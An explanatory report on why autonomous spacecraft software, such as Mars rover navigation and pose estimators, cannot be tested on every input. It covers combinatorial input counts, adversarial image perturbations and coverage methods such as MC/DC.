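# Why autonomous spacecraft software cannot be tested on every input

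## How does an autonomous spacecraft differ from an automated one?

Autonomous spacecraft software decides, on board and during the mission, what a spacecraft should do next. It steers rovers around rocks on Mars, controls landings and selects the pictures worth sending to Earth. Engineers test it before launch, but they cannot test it in every situation it might meet, because the possible combinations of sensor readings, internal states and events far outnumber the tests anyone could run. Automated spacecraft software has the same problem, but much less severely, because people wrote its responses in advance.

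### Why some decisions cannot wait for Earth

The usual reason for putting decisions on board is signal delay. Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres away, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), an account by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates NASA's Mars rovers. A radio signal needs about twelve and a half minutes to cross that distance. The round trip takes anywhere from 8 to 42 minutes, as Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone (2007) note in *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, which describes how JPL drove Spirit and Opportunity, the pair of rovers that landed in 2004. In practice the wait was much longer, because operators typically sent commands once per Martian day and planned the next day from whatever pictures came back. (The Moon is near enough to do without all this.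 In the 1970s Soviet operators steered the Lunokhod rovers across more than 40 km of it directly from Earth.)

Distance alone doesn't make autonomy necessary. Galileo and Cassini, which orbited Jupiter and Saturn, could run for up to 14 days on commands that people had prepared, because orbits are predictable. *Autonomy for Space Robots* (Nesnas, Fesq and Volpe, 2021) gives three conditions that must all hold before a mission requires autonomy: something changes in the spacecraft or its surroundings, nobody can predict the change, and the spacecraft has to respond before its next exchange with Earth. A rover slipping on a steep slope meets all three, as did the last stage of sampling by OSIRIS-REx, the NASA probe that briefly touched an asteroid to collect material.

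Landing is the standard example of an event that happens too fast for any operator to control, and the robotics volume of NASA's *Technology Roadmaps* (2015) notes that engineers build custom onboard software for it. A spacecraft meeting another one behind the Moon has no direct radio link to Earth, so it must manage by itself. A link can also fail, and *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) reports that NASA developed a camera-based navigation system for the Orion crew capsule that can complete the mission if contact with Earth is lost.

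Nesnas and colleagues fairly set out a respectable case against spacecraft autonomy. Sceptics hold that the situations a deep-space mission might face are too numerous, complex and unknown for onboard software to reason about. Since delays within the solar system are hours at worst, they argue, the spacecraft can ask experts and large computers on Earth. The reply is that this works only while operators can predict what their commands will do, and while the spacecraft has the power, time and bandwidth to wait for an answer. A lander on Jupiter's moon Europa might meet neither condition. Its power and heat limits would keep the mission short, and the best pictures of the surface have a resolution of 6 metres per pixel, far too coarse to show what is under the landing legs. I think this is a good reply to the argument about waiting, but it doesn't address the objection that there are too many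 possible situations for the software to reason about.

### Scripts and choices

Frost (2011), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Autonomous Systems in Space*, distinguishes automation from autonomy by who makes the choices. An automated system follows a script, possibly an elaborate one, in which people have already made every choice. When it meets a situation outside the script, it stops and "phones home" for help. An autonomous system makes choices itself and keeps working towards its objective when something unforeseen happens. Frost, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, illustrates the difference with a Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner. The owner tells it which floor to clean and when, and it works out the shape of the room and when to recharge. It still needs a person to clean its brushes and to help when it gets stuck.

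NASA defines autonomy as a system's ability to achieve its goals without external control. This is close to Frost's idea but not identical to it. Halfway through two weeks of prepared commands, Cassini was achieving goals without anyone controlling it, but it was mostly following a script. Fong (2018), in the NASA slides *Autonomous Systems*, removes most of the difference by interpreting the definition to require that a system be both self-sufficient and self-directed. A system running pre-planned instructions is not self-directed.

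In this report, automation means operating by instructions and responses that people fixed in advance. Autonomy is a system's ability to assess its situation and choose its own actions towards a goal, without outside control. People still set the goal. *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2020), a white paper led by JPL, describes systems that make and act on their own decisions "as directed by mission teams".

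### One rock, three kinds of software

Suppose operators want a rover like Spirit to drive ten metres over ground that looked clear in yesterday's pictures. A dip hides a 30 cm tall rock four metres along the route. The rover has at most 29 cm of ground clearance, and its operators normally avoid obstacles of 20 cm or more.

A timed command sequence for a rover might consist of "drive forward ten metres at 10:00" and "take a photograph at 10:20". If a rock is in the way, the rover drives into or onto it, because nothing in the sequence accounts for rocks. If the drive command fails, the spacecraft usually abandons the rest of the sequence and waits for its next contact with Earth, according to NASA. Timed sequences also waste time when nothing goes wrong, because their writers have to allow for the slowest plausible version of every step.

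A fixed rule adds a response to a condition. Spirit's software compared the rover's tilt with a preset limit eight times a second and stopped the wheels if the tilt stayed too high for a set number of readings. Another rule did the same for the electric current in each motor. With rules like these the rover starts up the rock, tips past the limit and halts. It's probably safe there, but it is going nowhere until someone on Earth has looked at the pictures. (A lander halfway through its descent has no such option, and a rule that says "stop and wait" is no use to it.)

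An onboard planner looks ahead. Spirit's was part of a driving mode called AutoNav, and Biesiadecki and colleagues describe how it worked:

1. The rover takes a stereo pair, meaning two pictures from slightly different positions, and computes from them how far away each visible point of ground is.
2. It sorts these points into a map of squares 20 cm on a side.
3. Around each square it fits a flat disc 2.6 m across, about the room that the rover needs to turn on the spot. It scores the ground there for slope, roughness and the height of any step, and keeps the worst of the three scores.
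4. It rates dozens of possible paths (normally 96) by the scores of the squares that they touch, with a preference for paths that lead towards the goal and for paths close to the current steering direction.
5. It drives along the best path and starts again. If no path rates well enough it takes pictures in the opposite direction, and if that doesn't help either, the drive ends.

The 30 cm rock exceeds the 20 cm limit for a step, so the squares around it score badly and the rover steers past it. No one on Earth needs to know the rock was there. Driving this way is slower, however. Spirit could cover 124 metres an hour when it drove blind along a prescribed path, but only 36 with AutoNav on easy ground and 10 among obstacles.

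Those five steps are arithmetic that programmers fixed before launch, and the list of paths is finite. But the programmers did not specify which pictures lead to which path. They wrote a procedure for selecting a path, and nobody knows which one it will produce for a particular hillside until the rover has photographed it.

### Why the boundary is hard to draw

Spirit and Opportunity had prescribed drives, stop rules and a planner, and human drivers chose the mode each day according to the terrain. By May 2005 the two rovers had driven more than 2,700 metres using the planner to avoid hazards. Nesnas and colleagues and Fong both say that most spacecraft still rely largely on prepared command sequences. Some have become more autonomous during flight. ASTERIA, a small space telescope in Earth orbit, tried "task networks" in place of timed sequences during its extended mission.

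In December 2025 the Perseverance rover made two drives, of 210 and 246 metres, that mixed automation with autonomy. A generative AI model, one of Anthropic's Claude models, planned the routes on Earth. It analysed orbital images and slope data and produced waypoints, the fixed spots where a rover takes up new instructions. Engineers then ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover, checking more than 500,000 telemetry variables, before sending them to Mars. The AI's output therefore reached the rover as ordinary commands, but the rover also made choices of its own on the way. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains that the animation shows operators why the rover took one path over others. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) separates autonomy from artificial intelligence, which an autonomous system may or may not use, and from automation,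 which is often a building block of autonomy.

People in the field disagree about where automation ends and autonomy begins. By Frost's test, the tilt rule is automation, because people chose the response in advance. But NASA describes a spectrum that begins with "local autonomy" inside one subsystem, where an action may simply follow a stimulus, and the tilt rule seems to qualify. Nesnas and colleagues also prefer a continuum, with automation at the low end. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) uses "Full Automation" for a level at which software develops and carries out courses of action for a whole mission, which Frost would surely call autonomy. In aviation, the RPAS Panel's *Autonomy and Automation*, a working paper on remotely piloted aircraft, reports so much confusion over the two terms that it recommends leaving autonomy out of the panel's scope.

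Frost's question is more useful for testing, because if people chose the responses beforehand, a tester can at least list them.

### The main kinds of autonomous software

Autonomy is rarely one program. The NASA taxonomy and Fong both break it into functions, and five kinds of software matter most for testing:

- Image interpretation turns camera or laser readings into something other programs can use, such as a map of slopes or the position of a crater.
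- Planning software takes goals and limits (power, time, memory) and searches for an order of activities that respects both.
- Execution software starts each task in the plan when its conditions hold, detects tasks that fail, and calls for a new plan when it needs one.
- Fault diagnosis compares sensor readings with those that a healthy spacecraft would produce, and narrows down which broken part could explain the difference.
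- Learned control replaces hand-written rules with a mathematical function, often a neural network, whose internal numbers a training program has adjusted on examples or simulated trials.

An autonomous spacecraft usually uses interpretation, planning and execution together. Frost recounts that in 2004, software on the Earth Observing 1 satellite detected unusual heat at Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica, scheduled a second observation and photographed the eruption. An error in any of the three steps could have lost the picture.

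### What a software test consists of

To test software, an engineer puts it into a known starting state, gives it an input, records the output and compares it with the correct one. The test oracle is whatever the engineer uses to determine the correct output.

The tilt rule is easy to test. The input is a series of tilt readings, the starting state is little more than a count of recent readings over the limit, and the oracle is the written limit. If the limit is 30 degrees and the readings stay at 31, the wheels must stop.

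AutoNav is harder to test in every respect. Its input is a pair of pictures. Its starting state includes the goal, the current steering direction and a stored map of ground the rover photographed earlier. All of these affect the ratings, so the same two pictures can correctly lead to different paths. The path the rover takes then determines which pictures its cameras take next. Because of this feedback, which engineers call a closed loop, testing one decision is not enough to test a drive. *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy* (Lin and Logsdon, 2026), a review prepared with a mentor at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, makes the same point about learned software, that evidence about the model alone does not automatically apply to the full system around it.

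A test also needs an oracle, which is a way to judge whether the rover chose correctly, and several of the 96 paths may be good. Cardoso, Kourtis and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Review of Verification and Validation for Space Autonomous Systems* that unless the surroundings are especially simple, nobody can list all the possible decisions and fix the correct answers beforehand. Testers can use a weaker oracle, such as the requirement that the rover must not hit an obstacle, but a rover that never moved would also pass.

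Engineers use evidence from tests and other methods for verification, which shows that software meets its written requirements, and validation, which shows that it does what its users need in real conditions. Software can pass verification but fail validation. Biesiadecki and colleagues give 20 degrees as an example of AutoNav's slope limit. A planner with that setting meets its requirements when it accepts a smooth 17-degree slope, but early in its mission Opportunity failed to drive straight up a 17-degree slope because the soil was loose. AutoNav measured the shape of the ground but not how well wheels would grip it, which is one reason human drivers continued to judge the terrain themselves.

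### Few rehearsals in the real place

Validation needs the real conditions, or something very like them, and these are hard to get for space missions. A car maker can drive a prototype on the roads its customers will use, but a planetary rover first drives on its terrain after landing, where nobody can repair it. Engineers therefore use substitutes. Frost mentions rovers, submarines and aircraft on Earth, which carry less cost and risk than spacecraft. Mars missions can also build their test models from earlier missions' measurements, but the first lander on an unvisited world has no such measurements.

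Tests on Earth don't reproduce every condition on Mars. During much of AutoNav's development on Earth, engineers used pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, and they learned only from pictures taken on Mars that 256 by 256 gave better maps. Even the higher resolution was not enough for Opportunity, which had landed on a plain of such fine grains that its wide-angle cameras could make out no large features four metres ahead. The team switched the planner to a narrower-angle pair of cameras, which could see the ground but took in less of the terrain around any obstacle.

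A team could fix those faults by changing settings from Earth. Robonaut2, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station, had gone through formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, before a fault appeared there. According to Cardoso and colleagues, data from its joint sensors could not be told apart from the signs of a genuinely high twisting force. As a safety measure, the control system froze and waited for instructions from Houston.

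## How many different inputs could the software receive?

Possible inputs are easiest to count for a camera. A digital picture is a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one small square, or pixel. An ordinary greyscale picture uses 8 bits per pixel, which allows $2^8 = 256$ levels from black (0) to white (255). If a program takes one picture at a time, its input space is the set of all pictures the grid can hold, and exhaustive testing would mean running the program on every one.

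### Counting the pictures

One pixel can take 256 values. With two pixels, each value of one can go with any value of the other, so there are 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible pictures. Three pixels allow 16,777,216. Engineers call this kind of growth, in which each added variable multiplies the number of cases, a combinatorial explosion. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels the calculation runs as follows:

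1. The grid has 512 × 512 = 262,144 pixels.
2. Each pixel contributes a factor of 256, so there are $256^{262,144}$ possible pictures.
3. Because 256 is $2^8$, this equals $2^{8 \times 262,144} = 2^{2,097,152}$. The exponent is just the number of bits in the picture.
4. Multiplying the exponent by the logarithm of 2 (about 0.30103) converts it to a power of ten. The result is roughly $4.5 \times 10^{631,305}$, a number of 631,306 digits.

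Printed at 3,000 digits a page, the number would fill a book of about 210 pages. That is the length of the number itself, before anyone prints a single picture. Other sizes and kinds of picture give different lengths:

| Picture | Bits | Digits in the number of possible pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, greyscale | 6,272 | 1,889 |
| 512 × 512, black and white only | 262,144 | 78,914 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 1,204,224 | 362,508 |
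| 256 × 256, colour | 1,572,864 | 473,480 |
| 512 × 512, greyscale | 2,097,152 | 631,306 |
| 512 × 512, colour | 6,291,456 | 1,893,917 |

Faster computers make almost no difference. A machine that had tested a billion pictures a second since the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago, would have finished about $4 \times 10^{26}$ tests by now. That is enough to cover every greyscale picture of eleven pixels but not every one of twelve. A machine a million times faster would have covered every picture only up to thirteen pixels.

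Real test campaigns cover far fewer inputs. *Case Studies in Verifying Spacecraft Autonomy* (Prokop, Dorney and colleagues, 2021) reports that engineers tested the Orion capsule's camera-based navigation system with 3,382 synthetic pictures of normal conditions and 2,299 of abnormal ones.

Researchers outside spaceflight have published the same calculation for other sizes of picture. In *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation*, Zhang and Wiklicky (2026) count $256^{784}$ possible inputs for a picture of 784 pixels, and give this as a reason to analyse a neural network mathematically instead of running it on every one. In *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) use a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels. Each pixel has 8 bits each of red, green and blue, which allows 16,777,216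 colours, so there are $16,777,216^{256 \times 256}$ possible pictures. They conclude that any collection of pictures is a tiny part of what a camera could sense, so developers should study which features their collection contains.

This calculation is easy to get badly wrong. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) gives the input space of a 224 by 224 colour picture as 224 × 224 × 3 × 256, or about 38.5 million. That multiplies the number of colour readings by the number of values each can take, when it should raise 256 to the power of the number of readings. The 38.5 million is the number of ways to pick one reading and set it to one value. Anyone who relied on it would think exhaustive testing easy, since testing that many pictures at a thousand a second would take less than eleven hours.

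### Memory, sequences and timing

The counts so far are for a program that processes one picture and retains nothing from it, but few spacecraft programs work that way. When Spirit and Opportunity landed, their software estimated how fast the wind was carrying them sideways by finding the same feature in successive photographs of the ground, as Prokop and colleagues describe. For a program that compares two 512 by 512 pictures, the number of possible inputs is the square of the number for one picture, and it has 1,262,612 digits. For a sequence of ten pictures, the number has 6,313,057 digits.

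Software that discards its old pictures may still keep what it worked out from them. If AutoNav's stored map had 50 by 50 squares and recorded only whether each was safe, there would be $2^{2,500}$ possible maps, a number with 753 digits, to combine with every new picture. Testers therefore have to consider the state space, which is all the situations the software and the spacecraft could be in, including what the software remembers. In a study for the US Institute for Defense Analyses on how to assess machine decisions, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues list four things that multiply in this way: current inputs, memory contents, mission contexts and possible courses of action.

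Timing multiplies the cases again. Spirit checked its tilt eight times a second, or 28,800 times an hour. Suppose that in one hour a motor stalls once, a message arrives once and the battery runs low once. If each event can fall at any check, there are $28,800^3$, or about 24 trillion, ways to time them. The great majority of these make no difference to the software. But programs sometimes fail only when one event arrives while they are still handling another, and a tester who has not found such a fault does not know which timings would trigger it.

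In a closed loop, the software's decisions change its later inputs, so a recording of an earlier drive cannot properly test a new planner. If the planner turns left where the recorded rover turned right, the next picture in the recording shows the wrong ground. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) write that traditional spacecraft testing often replays data from a simulation, and so cannot show how decisions change the vehicle's state over time. They add that behaviour also depends on timing, the middleware that carries messages between programs, and how the actual sensors and motors respond to commands.

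AutoNav usually has 96 paths to choose from at each step, so ten steps allow $96^{10}$, or about $6.6 \times 10^{19}$, sequences of choices. The rover's view at the end depends on which sequence it followed.

In one respect, though, the loop reduces the tester's work, because it rules out nearly all of the ten-picture sequences counted above. A rover that has moved half a metre cannot photograph an open plain and then the inside of a cave. Hobbs and colleagues also point out that a trained neural network usually gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. If the ground, the starting position and every slip of the wheels were fixed, a rover controlled by such a network would have only one possible drive. In practice the wheels slip by unpredictable amounts. If two drives differ by a few centimetres of slip, the next pictures will differ, and the rover may choose different paths.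 After that, the two drives have little in common.

Elaasar, Havelund and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomica*, a JPL project on automatic test generation, observe that the wide range of circumstances that makes autonomy desirable is also the reason it needs so many tests. Mission planners could use autonomy only where conditions are simple, but they would have little need for it there. Lin and Logsdon add that learned behaviour and closed loops make a complete specification as impractical as exhaustive testing.

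### Would a camera ever take such pictures?

One objection to the camera figures is that almost none of those pictures could ever come from a camera. Filling a grid with random brightness values produces something like the static on an untuned television. A navigation camera above the Moon will never return such an image, so there is no reason to test the software on it.

MNIST is a well-known collection of handwritten digits in pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. *SINVAD* (2020), which describes a way of generating test pictures for neural networks, points out that most random grids of that size look like static and far fewer show a digit. A computer search through all possible pictures will easily find some that a network gets wrong, but they tend to be meaningless. The paper therefore argues for searching only among plausible pictures.

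*Models, networks and algorithmic complexity* (2016) helps explain why the plausible set is so much smaller. A single program for drawing a hand could produce many pictures of hands when run with different settings and combined with suitable backgrounds. Similarly, the shape of the ground and the positions of the Sun and camera determine most of what appears in a picture of a planet's surface, so its 262,144 pixels cannot vary independently.

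The objection is correct about nearly every picture in the count. It still doesn't make exhaustive testing possible, and one way to see this is to count scenes instead of pixels. Take a camera on a lander, and describe its view by twelve quantities:

- the lander's height and its two horizontal coordinates
- the three angles that give its orientation
- the two angles that give the Sun's direction
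- the slope of the ground, the number of rocks, the dust in the air and the camera's exposure time

If a scene is described by twelve factors with ten levels each, there are $10^{12}$ possible scenes, and each one changes over time. Testing them at one per second would take about 31,700 years. Yuille and Liu (2018) make a similar calculation with larger numbers in *Deep Nets*, an opinion paper on the limits of neural networks in vision. They describe a picture of one object by 13 parameters, such as camera position, lighting and texture. With 1,000 values for each, they get $10^{39}$ possible pictures. They estimate that a person sees roughly $10^9$ images in a year.

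Such totals depend heavily on how finely one divides each quantity. With three levels instead of ten, the twelve quantities give only 531,441 scenes, about six days of testing at one a second. And the imaginary machine that tests a billion pictures a second would finish all $10^{12}$ in 17 minutes. So the scene count is a problem of cost, which more computers can reduce, whereas no amount of computing would help with a number of 631,306 digits. (The cost is real enough. A useful test has to draw the landscape, run the landing software and work out where the lander goes next, which takes rather longer than a billionth of a second.)

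Testing scenes at a few widely spaced levels is safe only if the software behaves the same way between those levels. Yuille and Liu found a counterexample when they tested an object detector on computer-generated views of a sofa, scoring it from 0 to 1. From one direction, with the camera 30 degrees above the horizontal, the detector scored 1.0. From the same direction at 60 degrees, it scored 0.1, perhaps because its training pictures had favoured certain viewpoints. Testing only at 30 degrees would have missed this failure.

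Yuille and Liu do not expect every visual task to have so many possible inputs. Medical scans, for example, vary comparatively little because the pancreas is always close to the duodenum. Images from a camera approaching a satellite of known shape probably also vary less than those from a rover among rocks, although changing sunlight adds variation.

Another way to answer the objection is to keep the scene the same. In a picture of a plain mid-grey surface, each pixel could stay as it is, become one level brighter or become one level darker. With three possibilities for each of 262,144 pixels, there are $3^{262,144}$ variants, a number with 125,075 digits. No one could tell them apart by eye. They are also realistic, because two photographs of the same grey wall usually differ by at least this much. Light reaches a sensor in slightly irregular amounts, and the electronics add noise. Nobody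 could therefore test every picture that the camera might return, even if the spacecraft only ever photographed one grey wall.

### When one grey level matters

Many programs don't need to be tested on more than one picture of the wall. For example, a program might add up the brightness of all the pixels. If each pixel moves one level up or down at random, the changes mostly cancel. The total typically shifts by about 512, the square root of the number of pixels, so the average shifts by only 1/512 of a level. Testers call such a set of variants an equivalence class, because one picture can stand for all of them.

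Such noise probably posed little danger to AutoNav either. It scored the ground over wide discs, so an error at one point should usually have had a limited effect. If two paths had almost equal ratings, a difference of one grey level might change which one AutoNav chose, but either would be acceptable. Its safety limits also left a margin of several centimetres, so underestimating a rock's height by one centimetre would have done no harm.

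The changes cancel out only if they are random. Suppose a program instead calculates a score by adding the brightness of half the pixels and subtracting the brightness of the other half. Someone who knows which pixels are in which half can brighten the added pixels and darken the subtracted ones by one level each. Every change then pushes the score in the same direction, so it moves by 262,144 instead of about 512. Random noise will not produce even a tenth of that shift, which would be about 51 times the typical random shift.

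For small enough changes to its input, a neural network often behaves much like a sum. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly, in a pattern calculated to make a network fail. In one example that Yuille and Liu reproduce, a network correctly labels a photograph of a king penguin but labels the altered version a chihuahua. The pattern was so faint that its makers had to magnify it ten times to print it.

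Their explanation is that a training collection contains only a tiny fraction of all possible images. Every training image has countless similar images that the network was not trained on, and it is likely to get some of them wrong.

Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation*, applied this to spacecraft. Their network estimates a satellite's pose, which means its position and orientation, from pictures that an approaching spacecraft takes. They trained it on computer-generated views of the satellite Jason-1, starting 60 metres away and ending at 10. To attack it they used a standard recipe called the fast gradient sign method:

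$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the original picture and $x'$ the altered one. $L$ measures how wrong the network's answer is, given its internal numbers $\theta$ and the true pose $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether brightening each pixel would make the answer worse or better. The recipe keeps only the gradient's sign and changes every pixel's brightness by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that makes the answer worse, as in the example of the sum.

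The attack illustrated in the paper uses an $\epsilon$ of 0.05, which on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 is about 13 of the 255 steps between black and white. The team built a second network to recognise attacks, and it was right 99.21% of the time in simulation and 96.29% of the time on laboratory pictures.

These failures are especially hard to find by testing because they can lie between pictures that the network handles correctly. Testers usually run learned controllers in many randomly chosen situations. The European Space Agency project *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) criticizes this method because the situations in between remain untested, however many the testers try.

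The danger to a spacecraft from deliberate attacks depends on whether anyone can get an attack pattern into its software. *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation* (2026) reports a trial on a real mobile robot and a drone, which navigated outdoors by matching camera frames to 500 stored pictures. The frames arrived ten times a second, and the researchers inserted calculated changes once a second. Over six routes, the attacks made the position estimates less accurate, as measured against GPS.

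That is good evidence that the effect also occurs outside simulation. However, the researchers inserted the changes into the robots' software rather than putting anything in front of the lens. An intruder with similar access to a spacecraft's computer would probably have simpler ways to ruin the mission.

Even when nobody designs them to mislead the software, changes to pictures can be large or systematic. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) describes how radiation damages camera sensors. Protons increase the dark current, the signal that a sensor produces without any light, and create defective pixels that switch between states. Temperature can also change a camera's focal length, as pictures from MESSENGER, NASA's Mercury orbiter, showed.

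Many pose estimators work from keypoints, such as the corners of a solar panel, and the estimate can be biased if some keypoints are missing or misplaced. Ten defective pixels can be arranged on a 512 by 512 sensor in about $4 \times 10^{47}$ ways. Few of those arrangements would put a defect where it would affect the estimate, and engineers can correct known faults, for instance by setting the software to ignore certain pixels. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) presents simulated images for studying such faults, including stray light, broken lines and pixels that are stuck bright.

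Lighting can change a great many pixels at once. *CAD-Free Learning of Spacecraft Pose Estimators via NeRF-Based Augmentations* (2026) reports on a pose network whose training began from just 400 pictures, taken under a lamp that imitates direct sunlight. On other pictures under the same lamp, which the network had never met, its error score was 0.096. Under soft, diffuse light it was 0.291, about three times as bad. (The paper regards both as good results, considering the poor quality of the training pictures.)

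The test pictures behind the lower score were all new grids of numbers, but the network performed well on them because they resembled the pictures it had learned from. A new picture becomes a problem when it differs from the training pictures in a way that the network's calculations are sensitive to.

Some researchers have concluded that testers should spend less effort on pixel noise. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026), a study of software that guides aircraft to a runway by camera, moves away from changes to individual pixels and tests changes in geometry and the environment, because these are closer to the hazards of real flight. The study used 100 randomly chosen pictures. Its priority seems right for preventing accidents, but not for a system that an enemy might attack.

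### Does anyone need to test them all?

A huge input space doesn't by itself make a program hard to test. Spirit's tilt rule is easy to test, even though nobody could run every series of readings it might receive. If each reading could have 256 values, one minute of driving (480 readings) allows $256^{480}$ different series, a number with 1,156 digits. In slides on autonomous systems, NIST (2023), the US standards institute, wrote that testing every state and every range of inputs was "already unachievable" for ordinary software.

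There are too many possible inputs to test them all, for the tilt rule as well as for a camera. Whether a tester needs to test them all depends on what the tester knows about how the program works.

In the extreme case, the tester knows only that the program looks at a picture of the ground and answers "safe" or "unsafe". *Models, networks and algorithmic complexity* points out that there are far more conceivable programs of this kind than pictures. Each picture could get either answer, so the number of programs is 2 raised to the power of the number of pictures. A test on one picture eliminates the half of these programs that give the other answer to that picture. Exactly half of the remaining programs answer "safe" to any given untested picture and half answer "unsafe", and this would still be true after a billion successful tests.

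Real testers always know something about the program they are testing. A tester who reads in the code that the tilt rule only counts readings over a limit has ruled out almost every conceivable program before running any tests.

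## Why can software with fixed branches be tested without trying every input?

Conventional software also has enormous input spaces. A program that adds two 32-bit whole numbers can receive $2^{32} \times 2^{32} = 2^{64}$ different pairs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. People trust computers to add even though nobody has run this test, so a large input space does not by itself make software untestable.

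Engineers can test a 32-bit adder without trying all $2^{64}$ pairs of numbers because they know how it works. In the simplest design, the circuit adds binary numbers column by column, as children do on paper. Each column receives one digit from each number and a carry from the column before it. Each of these is either 0 or 1, so a column has only eight possible inputs, and 32 columns need at most 256 checks. If all the checks pass and the columns are connected in the right order, all $2^{64}$ sums are correct.

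Software with fixed branches also has a structure that testers can exploit.

### Branches divide inputs into classes

A branch is a place in a program where a condition determines what happens next. Spirit's tilt rule has a branch that counts a reading towards a stop only if the tilt is above the limit. With a limit of 30 degrees, the program does the same thing at 31, 45 and 60 degrees. Readings above 30 degrees form an equivalence class, and one test can stand for all of them. Readings of 30 or less form another. The written requirement gives the correct response for each class.

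Programmers often make mistakes at the edge between two classes. If a programmer types "at least 30" instead of "more than 30", the program is right at 29 and 31 and wrong only at 30. NASA's *Multi-condition Software Requirements*, part of the agency's software engineering handbook, therefore recommends tests just below, at and just above each limit, and at least one more in the middle for a value that must stay within a range. In one of its examples, a program must report that the pressure is good when the reading is above 25 and below 45. If the readings are whole numbers, a tester would try 24, 25, 26, 35, 44, 45 and 46. Those seven tests are enough however many values the sensor can return.

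Classes also help when the software stores information about earlier readings. Suppose the tilt rule stops the wheels after four high readings in a row. Until then, it stores only the current number of consecutive high readings, which is zero, one, two or three. If the next reading can have 256 values, there are 4 × 256 = 1,024 situations, and a computer could quickly try them all. A rule that handles all of them correctly will also handle a series of any length correctly, because each step in the series is one of the 1,024. With three values around the limit instead of all 256, twelve tests would be enough. The argument fails if the rule stores anything else, but a tester can find that out by reading the code.

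*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a guide to testing aviation software, explains why this approach is practical. A specification should contain a finite list of behaviours that can each be checked. Testers can work through that list, whereas they could never work through every input. But the list may have gaps, and the code may do things that nobody asked for, so testers need some way to notice either problem.

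### Measuring how much of the code the tests have run

Coverage measures how much of the code a set of tests has exercised. Testers write tests from the requirements, then record which parts of the program those tests ran. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there. Hayhurst and colleagues insist that coverage is a measure and not a method of testing, since a test that runs a line of code without comparing the result with a requirement proves very little.

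NASA's handbook has a convenient example, a fault-protection rule with three conditions. The software must start an abort if the vehicle is off course, or if someone has commanded an abort and the command is valid. In code, the decision is "off course OR (abort commanded AND command valid)". Three yes-or-no conditions make $2^3 = 8$ combinations:

| Test | Off course | Abort commanded | Command valid | Correct response |
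|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | continue |
| 2 | no | no | yes | continue |
| 3 | no | yes | no | continue |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | abort |
| 5 | yes | no | no | abort |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | abort |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | abort |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | abort |

The weakest common measure is statement coverage, which requires the tests to run every line. Hayhurst and colleagues give an example with two successive decisions in which a single input runs every line. That input would still run every line if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and".

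Branch coverage, which the aviation guidelines call decision coverage, requires tests to make each decision come out both true and false. Tests 1 and 5 achieve it for the abort rule. But if a programmer forgot about abort commands and checked only whether the vehicle was off course, the program would still pass both tests.

Running all eight tests would expose any mistake in the logic of this decision. The trouble is that the number of combinations doubles with each added condition. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, is a compromise. It requires the tester to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay the same. Tests 2, 3, 4 and 7 are enough:

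- Tests 3 and 7 differ only in whether the vehicle is off course.
- Tests 2 and 4 differ only in whether anyone has commanded an abort.
- Tests 3 and 4 differ only in whether the command is valid.

In each pair the correct response changes from "continue" to "abort". The program that ignores abort commands fails test 4.

For a decision with $n$ conditions, MC/DC needs at least $n + 1$ tests, while testing every combination needs $2^n$. With ten conditions, the minimum is 11 tests instead of 1,024, and with twenty it is 21 instead of 1,048,576.

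The four MC/DC tests leave half of the abort table untested, so they can miss a bug. Suppose the programmer used an "exclusive or", which is true when one side is true but false when both are. The program would pass all four tests and fail only test 8, in which the vehicle is off course and someone has sent a valid abort command. The vehicle would keep flying when it should abort.

Regulators have accepted this risk. DO-178B, the aviation guideline that Hayhurst and colleagues explain, called for MC/DC for the most critical software, branch coverage for the next level down and statement coverage for the level below that. NASA also requires MC/DC for its safety-critical software unless a project obtains a waiver. Even MC/DC, a compromise, typically takes 85% to 90% or more of a software development budget, according to a NASA study cited by NIST.

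### When branches combine

All these measures apply to one decision at a time, but a program usually makes many. With $n$ branches in a row, there are up to $2^n$ paths through the code. Twenty branches allow more than a million paths and forty allow more than a trillion, even though two tests may be enough to take every branch both ways.

Some faults appear only on particular paths. For example, one branch might set a rover's speed reading to zero when the speed sensor fails, and a later branch might divide the remaining distance by the speed when operators request an arrival time. One test could have a failed sensor and no request, and another a working sensor and a request. Together, the tests would take each branch both ways, but neither would reveal that the program divides by zero when the sensor fails and operators request an arrival time.

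Loops make the number of paths grow faster, because the program reaches the same branch again on every pass. A loop that runs between one and ten times, with a single branch inside it, has 2,046 paths. If it can run up to 20 times, it has about 2.1 million.

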